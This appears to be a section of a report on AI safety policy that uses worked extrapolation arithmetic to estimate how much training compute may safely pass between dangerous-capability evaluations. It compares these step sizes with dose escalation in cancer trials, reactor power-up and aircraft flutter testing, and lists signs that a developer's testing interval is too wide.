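Suppose the previous model, trained with 1 unit of compute, passed 20 of 100 tasks and the new one, trained with 4 units, passes 50. The odds of success have risen fourfold with a fourfold increase in compute, so the slope θ of the logistic curve is 1. If a model becomes dangerous when it passes 90 percent of tasks, the odds have to rise another ninefold, which would take nine times as much compute, or 36 units.

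With only 100 tasks per model, both scores have a large random error, so the 95 percent range for the remaining distance runs from about 3.7x to 90x. A cautious developer would use 3.7x, which puts the earliest credible danger at 14.8 units, or day 222 of training. To get the results of a 30-day test by then without pausing training, staff must begin the test by day 192, at 12.8 units. The next step can therefore be at most 3.2x, compared with 8.5x if the developer had used the best estimate.

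Better tests would allow larger steps. With the same scores on 400 tasks, the range narrows to between about 5.3x and 20x. But if the developer also wanted to allow for a later fivefold gain, even this range would leave almost no room for another step.

Developers could get much of the data for this rule. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends running each important test on smaller models too, and using the results to forecast scores from effective compute. METR designed its time horizon metric partly for this kind of extrapolation, but had not yet confirmed that the metric rises smoothly with compute.

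The random error also leaves out other uncertainties. A new training method can change the slope, as it did when companies began training reasoning models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much computing power models may use during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. A developer therefore has to test every model with the same generous limit before fitting a curve.

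The score at which danger begins is harder to establish, and the 90 percent in this example is invented. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on what a model might do. Extrapolation is still the most promising of the three rules, because the developer can check each forecast against the next model.

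### How each field justifies its steps

The table lists the AI intervals alongside the rules from the other fields. "Habit" means people kept a rule because it seemed to work, and "margin" means they left room for error.

| Field | Step | Stated reason | Kind of justification | Consequence of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer trials, traditional doses | 100, 67, 50, 40, then 33 percent | Early doses should be far below the limit | Habit, with a good safety record | Severe side effects in a few patients, sometimes permanent or fatal |
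| Cancer trials, model-guided doses | Often one planned level at a time | Results so far give an estimate of the risk | Measured trend, sometimes with a margin | The same |
| Reactor, rise to full power | About 25 percent of rated power | Engineers have already analysed the plant at full power | Analysed design | Usually an automatic shutdown; possible damage to equipment |
| Reactor, approach to criticality | Up to half the predicted distance | Neutron counts show how close criticality is | Measured trend | A surge in power, which can be dangerous if it is fast |
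| Aircraft flutter tests | Smaller increments beyond speeds already flown | Damping may fall quickly | Measured trend, analysed design and a 15 percent margin | The structure may break up in flight |
| AI training, 2023–2024 | 2x, 4x or 6x effective compute | To catch changes early (OpenAI) or before the buffer runs out (Anthropic and Google) | Margin of unknown size; none stated by OpenAI | A dangerous model that someone may steal or misuse |

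### Signs that an interval is too wide

A developer will rarely know the true size of its buffer, but some events suggest that it is testing too seldom or with poor tests:

- **A model skips the warning stage.** It goes from below the alarm level to near or past the dangerous level between two assessments.
- **Scores fall outside the forecast range.** One surprise may be chance, but several in the same direction mean that the developer has the wrong slope.
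- **Results arrive too late.** Staff are still testing one model when the next test is due, or when the company has already released the model.
- **People later get much more out of a model than the testers did.** Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have stopped offering such a model to new customers if it could in fact pass the danger tests.
- **Models pass nearly every task.** The tests can then no longer show how much the next model has improved.
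- **Progress speeds up sharply.** *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold at five times a company's earlier rate of improvement, measured over at least three months. At that rate, six months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before.
- **The company relaxes the rule without explaining why.** *Silent Revision* (2026) found that Anthropic's announcement of its new reporting schedule did not mention that the fourfold trigger had gone.
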